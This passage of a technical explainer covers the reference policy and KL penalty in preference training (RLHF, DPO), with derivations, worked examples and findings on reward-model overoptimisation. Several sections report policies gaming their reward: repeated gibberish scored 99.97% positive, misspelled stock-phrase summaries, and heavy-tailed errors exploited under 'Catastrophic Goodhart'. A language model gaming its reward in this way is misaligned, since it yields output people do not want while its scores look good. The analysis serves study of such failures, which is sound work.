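# The reference policy in KL-regularised preference optimisation, and what replaces it when none is available

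## What a reference policy is and what the KL penalty does

A reference policy is a fixed probability distribution over behaviour that a language model or robot controller is kept close to while it learns from human preferences. Training rewards behaviour that people prefer and subtracts a penalty that grows as the system moves away from the reference policy. The penalty is usually a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, so the approach is called KL-regularised preference optimisation. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the best-known method of this kind, helped turn text predictors into assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

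For a language model, the reference policy is the model as it was just before preference training. A robot arm that learns from scratch has no earlier version worth staying close to, so something else must replace the reference policy or the KL penalty must be dropped. How much that matters depends on what the reference policy does in training, which can mostly be worked out from the mathematics.

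### Policies, preferences and rewards

A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is a prompt x, the action is a whole response y, and π(y|x) is the probability that the model produces y given x. Language models write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so π(y|x) is the product of the token probabilities, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. For a robot, the situation is a state, such as a set of joint angles and a camera image. The action is a motor command, and the robot uses the policy to choose a new one at every time step.

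To produce preference data, an annotator sees two responses to a prompt x and marks the better one. This yields a triple (x, y_w, y_l), where y_w is the winner and y_l the loser. In robotics, the annotator usually compares two short segments of behaviour. People tend to compare more reliably than they grade. Few raters could tell a response worth 7.3 from one worth 8.1, as Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence*, but the same raters can often pick the more accurate of the two.

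To turn such picks into numbers, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of the 1950s. Each response has a hidden reward r(x, y), a single number, and the chance that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here σ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives the formula from discrete choice theory. In this theory, a person perceives each option's reward plus random noise and picks the option with the higher total. If the noise follows a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, the result is the logistic formula.

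Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves all these probabilities unchanged, so comparisons fix rewards only up to a shift for each prompt. This limit turns out to be useful later. A more serious limit is that one number per response cannot represent cyclic majority preferences. Zeng and colleagues give an example with three people, each with consistent preferences, in which two prefer y₁ to y₂, two prefer y₂ to y₃, and two prefer y₃ to y₁. The best Bradley-Terry fit to that group gives all three responses the same reward.

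A reward model is a network, r_φ, that developers train on preference data under this assumption. Its loss is the average of −log σ(r_φ(x, y_w) − r_φ(x, y_l)) over the dataset, which amounts to logistic regression on reward differences. The trained model is a proxy for what people want. Its rewards roughly match their choices on the kinds of response they compared, but it also assigns a reward to every other response.

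### The objective and its exact solution

Those other responses are the trouble with simply maximising r_φ. A search for the highest score over everything a model could write will tend to end where the proxy is wrong, and the KL penalty is there to confine the search. For a given prompt the divergence is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

where π_ref is the reference policy. This is the average log ratio of the two probabilities over responses drawn from π. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise, and it is not symmetric. Because the average runs over responses from π, a response that is common under π and rare under π_ref is expensive, while narrowing down to something the reference already favoured is cheap. A policy that always gives a response with reference probability 0.70 lies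 log(1/0.70) = 0.36 nats away. One that always gives a response with reference probability 0.01 lies 4.6 nats away. Where π_ref is exactly zero, any use of the response costs infinitely much.

The KL-regularised objective, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state it in *Direct Preference Optimization*, is to choose π so as to maximise

E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

with prompts from a dataset and responses from π. The number β is an exchange rate between nats and reward. At β = 1, moving one nat away from the reference is worthwhile only if it earns more than one unit of expected reward. A larger β keeps the policy closer.

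This problem has an exact solution, and the algebra is short. Fix a prompt and drop x from the notation. The quantity to maximise is

Σ_y π(y) [ r(y) − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ]

Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation of

Σ_y π(y) [ log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) − r(y)/β ]

Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), the reward can move inside the other logarithm:

Σ_y π(y) log( π(y) / [ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) ] )

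That would be a KL divergence if the expression in square brackets summed to one. It does not, so call its sum Z and divide by it. Restoring x, define

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

The quantity to minimise is now KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z. Z does not depend on π, so we only need to minimise the KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical. The optimum is therefore π*.

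The best policy is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Z rescales the results so that they sum to one. Zhao reaches the same formula with Lagrange multipliers and stresses that the reference must give some probability to every response that the policy might use. A response with reference probability zero stays at zero however high its reward. Neural language models rarely output an exact zero, but they give most strings of words so little probability that the effect is often the same in practice.

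Nobody can compute Z for a real language model. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, according to Zeng and colleagues, which allows more than 10^500 different hundred-token responses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) therefore approaches π* by trial and error. The model being trained, π_θ, generates responses. The training program scores each one as r_φ(x, y) − β log(π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of responses that score well.

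### Three responses

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. The starting model nearly always gives A or B, but the reward model scores C highest.

| Response | Reference probability | Proxy reward | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.25 | Optimum, uniform reference, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.0004 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.29 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
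| C | 0.01 | 3 | 0.12 | 0.99 | 0.84 |

At β = 1 the three factors are e⁰ = 1, e¹ = 2.72 and e³ = 20.1. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives 0.70, 0.79 and 0.20, which sum to Z = 1.69, and dividing by Z gives the fourth column. Average reward rises from 0.32 to 0.82, with a KL penalty of 0.30 nats. C becomes twelve times as likely but is still the least likely of the three. A policy that always gave C would get the full reward of 3 but a penalty of 4.6, for a net score of −1.6, which is worse than leaving the reference policy unchanged.

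At β = 0.25 the factor for C becomes e¹², about 163,000, which outweighs its reference probability of 0.01, so C gets 99% of the probability. The divergence is 4.5 nats, close to the maximum of 4.6 for any policy here.

The reference policy gives A 70 times the probability of C, so an error in the reward model can make C more likely than A only if it raises C's reward above A's by more than β log 70. That threshold is 4.2 units at β = 1 and 1.1 units at β = 0.25. The last column of the table keeps the rewards and β = 1 but removes A's initial advantage, which gives C a probability of 0.84.

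The KL penalty holds C back equally whether it is an excellent answer that the starting model seldom finds or flattery that the reward model overrates. Using the reference as a safeguard therefore assumes that rare responses with high scores are more often reward-model errors than good answers. This seems a sensible assumption for a model that already writes well. But when a controller does not yet do anything well, nearly all good behaviour is rare under the reference, so the penalty holds it back too.

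### From the optimum to the DPO loss

The formula for π* gives the policy that a reward calls for. Rafailov and colleagues read it in the other direction. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

Up to a term that depends only on the prompt, then, the reward of a response is the logarithm of how much more probable the response has become since the reference. The term with Z is still impossible to compute, but the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and there it cancels:

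r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) = β log( π*(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π*(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) )

In the example with β = 1, the optimal policy multiplies the reference probabilities of A, B and C by 0.59, 1.61 and 11.9. The logarithms of these factors are −0.52, 0.48 and 2.48. Each is 0.52, or log Z, below the original reward of 0, 1 or 3, so the gaps of 1 and 2 between the rewards are preserved exactly.

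Substituting this difference into the Bradley-Terry formula, and putting the policy in training, π_θ, in place of π*, leads to the loss of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO):

L_DPO = −E[ log σ( β log( π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ) ]

The loss is averaged over the preference pairs, and training needs no separate reward model or fresh responses from the policy. When π_θ starts as a copy of the reference, every log ratio is zero, so every pair begins with the same loss, log 2, regardless of how probable its two responses were. Each update then raises the log probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, with a strength proportional to σ(r̂_l − r̂_w), where r̂ is β times the log ratio of a response. This weight is near one for a pair the policy orders badly and near zero for a pair it already separates well.

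The loss compares what Zhao calls "reference-corrected" log odds, and the correction can change which response in a pair counts as preferred. At β = 1, the optimal policy gives B a probability of 0.47 and C only 0.12. Relative to the reference policy, C's probability has risen twelvefold and B's by a factor of 1.6, so this is the right policy for people who choose C over B 88% of the time. A loss built on raw probabilities would instead count it as a preference for B, by about four to one.

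In DPO, β determines how far the policy must move from the reference policy to represent a preference of a given strength. An 88% preference corresponds to a reward gap of 2, so the log ratios of the two responses, each summed over all its tokens, must differ by 2/β. Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default, which makes the difference 20 nats, and β = 0.5 for summarising forum posts, which makes it 4 nats.

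The DPO loss is derived from the KL-regularised objective, but the KL penalty in that objective covers every response the policy might produce, whereas the DPO loss contains only the responses in the pairs. Zeng and colleagues reproduce a small case that isolates this difference. The reference gives y₁ and y₂ a probability of 0.5 each and y₃ none, and the data contain a single comparison, in which y₁ is preferred to y₂. The DPO loss reaches its minimum once y₂ has probability zero, however the remaining probability is divided between y₁ and y₃. DPO can therefore yield a policy that produces y₃, a response that no annotator saw and that the reference ruled out. RLHF cannot, because giving y₃ any probability makes the KL penalty infinite. The case is extreme, since the reference gives y₃ a probability of exactly zero and the data contain only one comparison.

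### A uniform reference is an entropy bonus

If no distribution over actions deserves special trust, one candidate for a reference is the distribution that favours nothing. With N possible actions, each at probability 1/N, the divergence becomes

KL(π ‖ uniform) = Σ_a π(a) log π(a) + log N = log N − H(π)

where H(π) = −Σ_a π(a) log π(a) is the entropy of the policy. Entropy measures randomness: it is zero for a policy that always does the same thing and log N for one that picks evenly. The penalty −β KL is therefore equal to βH(π) − β log N, a bonus for randomness plus a constant, and the constant has no effect on which policy is best. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, a standard approach in robot control, adds exactly such a bonus. Springenberg, Heess and colleagues (2020), in *Local Search for Policy Iteration in Continuous Control*, likewise describe its objective as the KL-regularised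 one with plain entropy in place of the divergence.

In a task with many time steps, the constant appears at every step, so it is harmless only if all episodes have the same length. If lengths vary, an entropy bonus over discrete actions favours long episodes and a KL penalty favours short ones.

Most robot commands are continuous, and a uniform density over continuous actions needs a bounded range. If a motor accepts torques between −1 and 1, the density is one half throughout, but no density can be uniform over the whole real line. The entropy of continuous actions also depends on their units. A position spread evenly over one metre has an entropy of log 1 = 0 when measured in metres and log 100 ≈ 4.6 nats when measured in centimetres. Switching from metres to centimetres adds the same amount to every policy's entropy, so the ranking of policies stays the same, but a fixed entropy target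 would need resetting.

A non-linear change of variable is worse, because it can change which policy counts as the most random. Suppose a policy picks a vehicle's speed between 0 and 10 metres per second. If it is uniform over speed, it chooses less than 5 half of the time. The same action can be described by braking distance, which grows roughly with the square of speed. A policy uniform over braking distance chooses speeds below 5 only about a quarter of the time. Each policy is the most random one under its own choice of variable. The divergence from a reference policy doesn't depend on that choice, because a change of variable multiplies both densities by the same factor and leaves their ratio unchanged.

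### Where the objective came from

Control engineers used this kind of objective well before anyone applied it to text. Bhole, Mahmoudi Filabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control*, trace it to work by Kárný in 1996, which treated control as matching the distribution of a system's trajectories to a desired one and measured the mismatch with the KL divergence. In Todorov's *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (2006), the penalty compares the controlled system with the same system left alone. The reference therefore comes from physics, as when a pendulum swings with its motor off. Todorov explains in lecture slides (2014) that the controller may impose any motion but is penalised for pushing the system off its passive dynamics. Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, recast such problems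 as KL minimisation, so that methods for probabilistic inference could approximate the best controls.

*Sequence Tutor* (2016) applied KL control to sequence generation models. Its prior policy was a sequence model trained by maximum likelihood, and the aim was to train a new model that earns more reward while staying close to the prior. Preference training of language models uses the same setup with a learned reward.

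The solution has the same form for tasks with many steps. Springenberg and colleagues write the best policy as proportional to π_ref(a|s) exp(Q(s, a)/α), where α is their symbol for β and Q(s, a) is the expected reward from taking action a in state s and continuing from there, minus future penalties. They also separate algorithms that keep the reference fixed from those that alternate between updating the policy and updating the reference. With a fixed reference, the final policy is still a trade-off between reward and closeness to the reference, whereas an updated reference slows the policy's change but can let it converge to the optimum of the reward alone.

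A language model has a natural reference because preference training comes late. By then the model has been trained on a large body of text, more than 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3, and fine-tuned to imitate good responses. The resulting supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model writes fluently, gives nearly every response some probability and, in the standard procedure, generated the responses that annotators compared. It is the usual choice of reference, as Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*. Where the original SFT model is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues train a substitute on the preferred responses alone. By contrast, a robot controller that learns from scratch begins as a network with random weights. Its first actions are arbitrary, so staying close to them would preserve nothing. For a policy designed from scratch, Bhole and colleagues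 set the reference equal to the policy being optimised, which makes the divergence always zero and removes the penalty. They recommend the penalty where a meaningful baseline exists, such as expert demonstrations, a safe prior or a controller that already keeps the machine stable.

### Four jobs in one distribution

When a good SFT model is the reference policy, it serves several purposes at once, and these are easy to mistake for one. They have to be considered separately when no reference is available, because a substitute may serve one purpose well and another not at all.

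The reference preserves existing competence. At the optimum, responses with equal rewards keep their reference proportions, so if all responses to a prompt have the same reward, the optimum is the reference itself. Grammar, factual knowledge and varied phrasing therefore survive training even if no annotator compared two responses on those points. Rafailov and colleagues give preserving diversity as one reason for the constraint. A uniform reference has no competence to preserve. It keeps behaviour varied, and in a robot, evenly varied motor commands cause shaking.

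The KL penalty also limits the exploitation of a flawed reward because, as Rafailov and colleagues explain, it keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate. This depends on the reference matching the preference data. A reference that favours responses unlike those the annotators compared would keep the policy where the reward model is unreliable, so a small KL divergence would not indicate that the rewards were accurate.

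The reference policy also matters for actions that appear in no comparison, where the problem is missing information rather than the wrong information of the previous case. A reward model still scores these actions, but the score is a guess. If that score is neither unusually high nor unusually low, the action keeps roughly its reference probability, which is low for gibberish and higher for a sensible paraphrase of something annotators liked. When actions are continuous commands, almost every exact action is absent from the data, and a uniform reference assigns the same density to a gentle correction and a violent jerk. The DPO loss only partly keeps unseen actions near their reference probabilities, as the case with y₃ showed.

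Finally, the reference gives each response in a pair a baseline. DPO needs this baseline because its reward is a change in probability from the reference, whereas RLHF can learn a reward without one by comparing the reward model's scores directly. If the reference is uniform and the two responses have the same length, their baselines are equal and cancel, leaving −log σ(β log π_θ(y_w|x) − β log π_θ(y_l|x)), a loss on raw probabilities. This loss would penalise the policy that gives C a probability of 0.12 and B 0.47, although that policy is optimal for the rewards in the example.

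## Reinforcement learning from human feedback: the KL penalty on a language model

A supervised fine-tuned language model is a better reference policy than most, so this is where a KL penalty is most likely to work. Developers use the responses that the policy generates during training to estimate its divergence from the reference.

### A penalty computed from sampled text

The policy writes a response y to a prompt x. The training program then passes the same text through the frozen reference model and records the probability this model gives to each token. The log ratio of the whole response is the sum of the log ratios of its tokens:

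log( π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) = Σ_t log( π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t) )

where y_t is the token at position t and y_<t is everything before it. Take a response of four tokens to which the policy gave probabilities of 0.6, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4, and the reference 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5. The log ratios are 0.69, 0, 0.41 and −0.22, which sum to 0.88. With β = 0.05, the program subtracts 0.044 from the response's reward. The last token lowers the penalty because the policy gave it less probability than the reference did. The total for a single response can even be negative, although the KL divergence itself cannot.

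The reward model scores only the complete response, whereas the log ratio is available at every token. Implementations therefore usually subtract β times the log ratio at each token and add the reward model's score at the last one. The total reward is the same as if the whole penalty were subtracted at the end, but the learning algorithm receives the penalty at the tokens where the policy departed from the reference.

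This arrangement uses a lot of memory. Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, count four language models in a standard setup with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm: the policy, the reward model, the reference, and a critic that predicts future reward. The reference is one of the less demanding models, since it never needs updating, and engineers often store it at lower numerical precision.

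Developers can either fix β or fix the divergence they want. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, did both. They used β = 0.1 for summarising news articles and β = 0.03 for Reddit posts. But runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. For other experiments they chose a target and adjusted β with a simple controller:

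e = (KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2
new β = β × (1 + 0.1e)

If the policy's KL divergence from the reference is twice the target, β rises by 2% per update and so doubles in about 35 updates. If the divergence is below the target, β falls and lets the policy move further from the reference. The target also doesn't depend on the scale of the reward. Multiplying every reward by ten makes a fixed β ten times weaker relative to the reward, but the controller would compensate by raising β.

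### What happened when the penalty was weak

Ziegler and colleagues trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style. They trained it on 5,000 labeller choices of the best of four continuations, with KL targets of 10 nats for cheerfulness and 6 for description. People preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's for 88% and 86% of the passages, respectively. The instructions asked labellers to judge style, and the researchers relied on the KL term to keep the text coherent and on topic, so the reference policy partly defined the task.

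They also ran the cheerfulness task without the KL penalty, using a classifier trained on Amazon reviews in place of the labellers. The model answered different passages with the same string, "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", and the classifier rated its output 99.97% positive on average. Replacing the penalty with an entropy bonus produced more varied gibberish with about the same score.

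A coding error showed the opposite failure, in which a good reference can keep a model's language intact while the reward makes its content terrible. The error reversed the sign of the reward, which would normally have produced incoherent text, but it also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, and the combination still kept the model close to natural language. The labellers had been told to give sexually explicit continuations very low ratings, so the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening.

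Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied the method to Reddit posts with larger models and β = 0.05. Labellers preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a supervised model ten times the size. The researchers then trained several policies against an earlier reward model, using KL penalties of different strengths, and had labellers judge the summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but with further optimisation labellers preferred them less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually the summaries got worse as their reward-model scores rose.

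Their samples from a policy 250 nats from the reference illustrate this. For a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics, the summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Summaries of other posts repeated the same stock phrases and misspellings. The summaries still conveyed the rough gist of each post, but the policy had exploited the reward model by writing in a peculiar style that it scored highly.

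### The overoptimisation curves

Measuring this effect carefully takes far more human judgments than most projects can afford. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as the winner. The researchers trained proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the policy's gold score, which they could compute as often as they liked.

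They optimised with PPO, using no KL penalty except in a dedicated experiment, and with best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses from the initial model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n involves no training, and its divergence from the initial model can be calculated as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 6 nats for n = 1,000.

One example shows the problem in miniature. Asked what is full of holes but still holds water, the initial model's best answer out of 10, according to a small proxy, was "A sponge". Out of 100, the proxy's choice was a sentence about tornadoes. The proxy score had risen from 0.23 to 0.90 and the gold score had dropped from 0.48 to −0.34. Single questions behave erratically, and the same search later found better answers, but the averages over many questions were smooth. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b for two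 fitted constants, the gold score followed

best-of-n: d (a − b d)
reinforcement learning: d (a − b log d)

Gao and colleagues call the constants a and b α and β, but their β is unrelated to the penalty strength. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. Setting the derivative to zero gives a best-of-n peak at d = a/2b, and the gold score returns to its starting value at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1), and the score returns to its starting value at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. The researchers proposed the best-of-n formula from data up to 6 nats and then confirmed it up to 10 nats, using n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at zero, so they doubt that it holds for very small divergences.

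Larger proxies had a smaller b and so lost less to overoptimisation. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and gained less, but the score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to achieve a given improvement, so a KL limit that suits one method doesn't suit the other.

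Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty and found that, at any given divergence from the reference policy, runs with the penalty reached a higher proxy score than runs without it, but no better gold score. The penalty made training settle earlier on the same curve of gold score against divergence, much like stopping an unpenalised run early. They warn that this finding could be particularly sensitive to training settings. PPO also limits how far each update moves the policy from a recent copy of itself, so even the unpenalised runs were somewhat constrained.

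This is less surprising given what the KL-regularised objective optimises. Its exact solution has the highest proxy reward of any policy at its distance from the reference, but the derivation doesn't show that it has the highest true reward. If the result holds generally, a KL penalty is useful mainly for deciding where training stops, and a developer who could reliably tell when the gold score peaks could do as well by stopping there. Few developers can tell, because they have no gold score outside an experiment like this.

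### What later work has changed

The same curve also describes methods with no separate reward model, so these methods are subject to overoptimisation too. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), the curve fits the GPT-4-judged win rates of policies trained by DPO and related methods, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. In their model, responses have independent, normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation σ, and a given prompt makes a fraction p of all responses relevant. With M comparisons and a divergence of at most K nats, the average gain over the reference is at most

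σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

The gain grows with the square root of the KL budget up to a limit set by the amount of data. More divergence beyond that limit adds no gain, so the budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Doubling the data justifies only about 0.7 nats more. Taken literally, with p at its maximum of 1, this result gives a budget of about 12 nats for the 64,832 comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues released. Their policy at 250 nats was far beyond that, even allowing for the inefficiency of reinforcement learning.

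Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score reached with each proxy rose with the square root of log M, with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy. A fit to log M did almost as well, at 0.990, while fits to √M and M reached only 0.803 and 0.571. The evidence for slow growth is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the square root. The researchers selected or reweighted samples from the reference and did not train a policy, so the rule still needs a test under reinforcement learning.

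The source of the reward has also changed since 2022. According to Besta and colleagues, training for reasoning now often replaces the learned reward model with an automatic check, such as unit tests for code or an exact match with a known answer. Many systems also drop the critic. Gao's curves describe reward models learned from comparisons, so they may not apply to automatic checks.

### What a KL budget guarantees

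The experiments show what tends to happen at a given divergence. Two inequalities limit what can happen. Both follow from a standard result that Aouad and colleagues use in their proof. For any function f of the response,

E_π[f] ≤ KL(π ‖ π_ref) + log E_ref[e^f]

where the first average is over the policy's responses and the second over the reference's.

For the first inequality, suppose that a reward r always lies within a range of width R and has an average of r̄ under the reference. Set f = t(r − r̄) for some positive number t. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard bound for quantities with a limited range, says that the last term is then at most t²R²/8. Dividing by t gives a shift in expected reward of at most KL/t + tR²/8. This is smallest at t = √(8 KL)/R, so

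|change in expected reward| ≤ R √(KL/2)

The absolute value is justified because the same argument applies to −r. The inequality holds for any bounded measure of quality, including a true reward that nobody knows how to write down. A developer who keeps the divergence at 0.02 nats knows that true quality has fallen by no more than a tenth of its range. At 2 nats, the limit equals R, the most that any average could shift. Ziegler and colleagues allowed 6 to 10 nats, well beyond this point, where protection against a bad reward model depends on how training behaves in practice.

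The second inequality concerns a particular kind of behaviour, such as giving instructions for a crime, which has probability p under the reference. Set f = ln(1/p) when the behaviour occurs and zero otherwise. The average of e^f under the reference is p × (1/p) + (1 − p), which is less than 2, so

probability under the policy ≤ (KL + ln 2) / ln(1/p)

For a behaviour with a one-in-a-billion probability under the reference policy and a budget of 10 nats, the numerator is 10.69 and the denominator is 20.72, which gives a bound of about 52%. The bound is nearly exact here, because a policy that produces the behaviour 51.6% of the time and otherwise acts as the reference does has a KL divergence of 10 nats from the reference. Keeping the same behaviour below 1% would require a budget of about 0.15 nats.

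The bound shows what the KL limit permits, but training will find the behaviour only if the reward favours it. The bound still shows why a behaviour's rarity under the reference is weak reassurance. The limit is also an average over prompts, so a policy could diverge by 1,000 nats on one prompt in a hundred, match the reference on the rest and still average 10. If developers periodically reset the reference to the current policy, the limit applies afresh from each reset. The divergence also compares words or actions without regard to their consequences, which is why some control methods penalise differences in the states a system visits.

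### Estimated and clipped penalties

These guarantees assume that the true divergence is known. In practice, a few responses with very large log ratios can dominate the estimate and make training unstable, so developers often clip each response's log ratio to between −τ and τ, for some threshold τ. Tang, Chen and He (2026) analyse the error that clipping introduces in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*. They compare the objective a developer measures with the intended objective, which uses the true reward and the exact KL divergence, and divide the difference into three parts.

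Sampling error comes from using a limited number of prompts, n, and a limited number of responses to each, m. For a fixed policy and rewards between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ it is at most

(1 + 2βτ) × ( √(log(4/δ) / 2n) + √(log(4/δ) / 2nm) )

With β = 0.1, τ = 10, 1,000 prompts and four responses to each, the bound at 95% confidence is 0.21. Unlimited responses to the same prompts would lower it only to 0.14, whereas new prompts reduce both terms of the bound. A lower τ also reduces the bound, since clipping limits how much any one response can contribute.

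Lowering τ increases the clipping error, which more data does not reduce. With τ = 10, a response with a log ratio of 100 incurs the same penalty as one with a log ratio of 10. Because the penalty stops increasing above τ, a small clipped estimate no longer implies the limits on rare behaviour described above.

The remaining part is the reward model's error on the policy's own responses. Tang and colleagues bound it by the root-mean-square error on the training data times a coefficient C, which measures how far the policy has moved from those data. If the reference generated the data and the prompts are the same, C is at least e^(KL/2), which is 2.7 at 2 nats and 148 at 10. At 10 nats, a root-mean-square error of 0.01 on the training data therefore gives a bound of at least 1.5, more than the whole range of the reward. Actual errors are probably much smaller, but the calculation shows how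 quickly accuracy on the reference's responses stops being evidence of accuracy on the policy's.

### Heavy-tailed errors in the reward

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) argues that the KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially with its size. Suppose that under the reference the chance of an error above t is 1/t². Errors above one million then have a probability of 10⁻¹². A policy can produce such responses one time in a thousand, and otherwise copy the reference, with a KL divergence of only 0.02 nats. Its average proxy reward rises by at least 1,000, yet 99.9% of its output is unchanged, so people are no better off. If the policy targets even larger errors, the proxy reward grows much faster than the KL divergence, so no fixed β prevents this failure.

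When reward errors are light-tailed, a policy can't exploit them to raise its average reward greatly while keeping the KL divergence small. If the chance of an error above t is e^(−t), raising the average reward by 1,000 in this way requires a KL divergence of about 1,000 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that, with light-tailed errors, relaxing the penalty lets the optimal policy achieve arbitrarily high true utility.

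The best reply to their objection comes from their own experiments. They searched for responses with extreme scores and found that the reward models they tested were consistent with light-tailed errors. They worry about future sources of reward, since heavy tails are common in real-world quantities. A developer can also limit the reward to a fixed range, in which case the first inequality above rules out unlimited gains at small divergences. A reward model can still be inaccurate if its errors are light-tailed or its range is limited. Gao and colleagues point out that independent, normally distributed noise, which is light-tailed, would slow the rise of the gold score but never reverse it. They saw the score fall, and mainly blame proxies that fail outside their training data, for instance by rewarding length long after extra length has stopped helping.

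### A reference that is only a guess about people

The other main objection concerns the reference itself. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), Cohen and colleagues start from the fact that a language model used as a reference is a prediction of what people would write. Staying close to an uncertain prediction of a trusted person may not offer the reassurance that staying close to the person would, because a good predictor gives some probability to everything it cannot rule out.

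Suppose that in an unfamiliar situation the predictor gives a weight of one in a thousand to the hypothesis that the person will say nothing from now on. A policy that stays silent forever then has a KL divergence from the predictor of at most ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, however long the conversation lasts. After the first few silences, the predictor assigns a high probability to more silence, so staying silent adds almost nothing to the divergence. The real person might never have behaved this way, in which case the policy's divergence from the person would be infinite. The penalty is weakest for simple behaviours, because a predictor that favours simple explanations gives them more weight.

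Cohen and colleagues prove results of this kind for an idealised Bayesian predictor. They acknowledge that systems at the time were too weak to show the exact failure, but they fine-tuned a language model with reinforcement learning and found behaviour suggesting that the theory is relevant. The argument is strongest for long tasks in new situations, where after one early departure from the reference policy, many later ones can add little to the KL penalty. It is much weaker for a 48-token summary of an ordinary Reddit post.

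More demonstrations would help in familiar situations but could not show what a person would do in every new one. Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious predictor, which assigns each action the lowest probability that any of its plausible hypotheses assigns it. The remaining probability goes to requesting help from a person. A policy close to this reference would also be close to the person's behaviour, provided that one of the plausible hypotheses describes the person correctly. They present this as a theoretical alternative, and it would require people to be available whenever the hypotheses assign different probabilities.

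## Direct Preference Optimization with a supervised fine-tuned reference

RLHF applies its KL penalty to text that the policy has just written. DPO writes no text during training, so the reference can influence the policy only through the pairs in the dataset. Take the difference in log probability between the winner and the loser of a pair, first under the policy and then under the reference:

Δ_θ = log π_θ(y_w|x) − log π_θ(y_l|x)
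Δ_ref = log π_ref(y_w|x) − log π_ref(y_l|x)

The DPO loss for the pair is −log σ(β(Δ_θ − Δ_ref)). The reference affects the loss only through the number Δ_ref, which stays fixed throughout training. A developer can therefore compute Δ_ref for every pair in advance and then remove the reference model from memory.

### The reference as a weight on each pair

Each DPO update raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's, and the reference affects only the update's weight. This weight is σ(−β(Δ_θ − Δ_ref)), which starts at one half and shrinks as the policy's margin Δ_θ grows beyond the reference's margin Δ_ref. Because the weight is always positive, the update for a single pair never pulls the policy back towards the reference.

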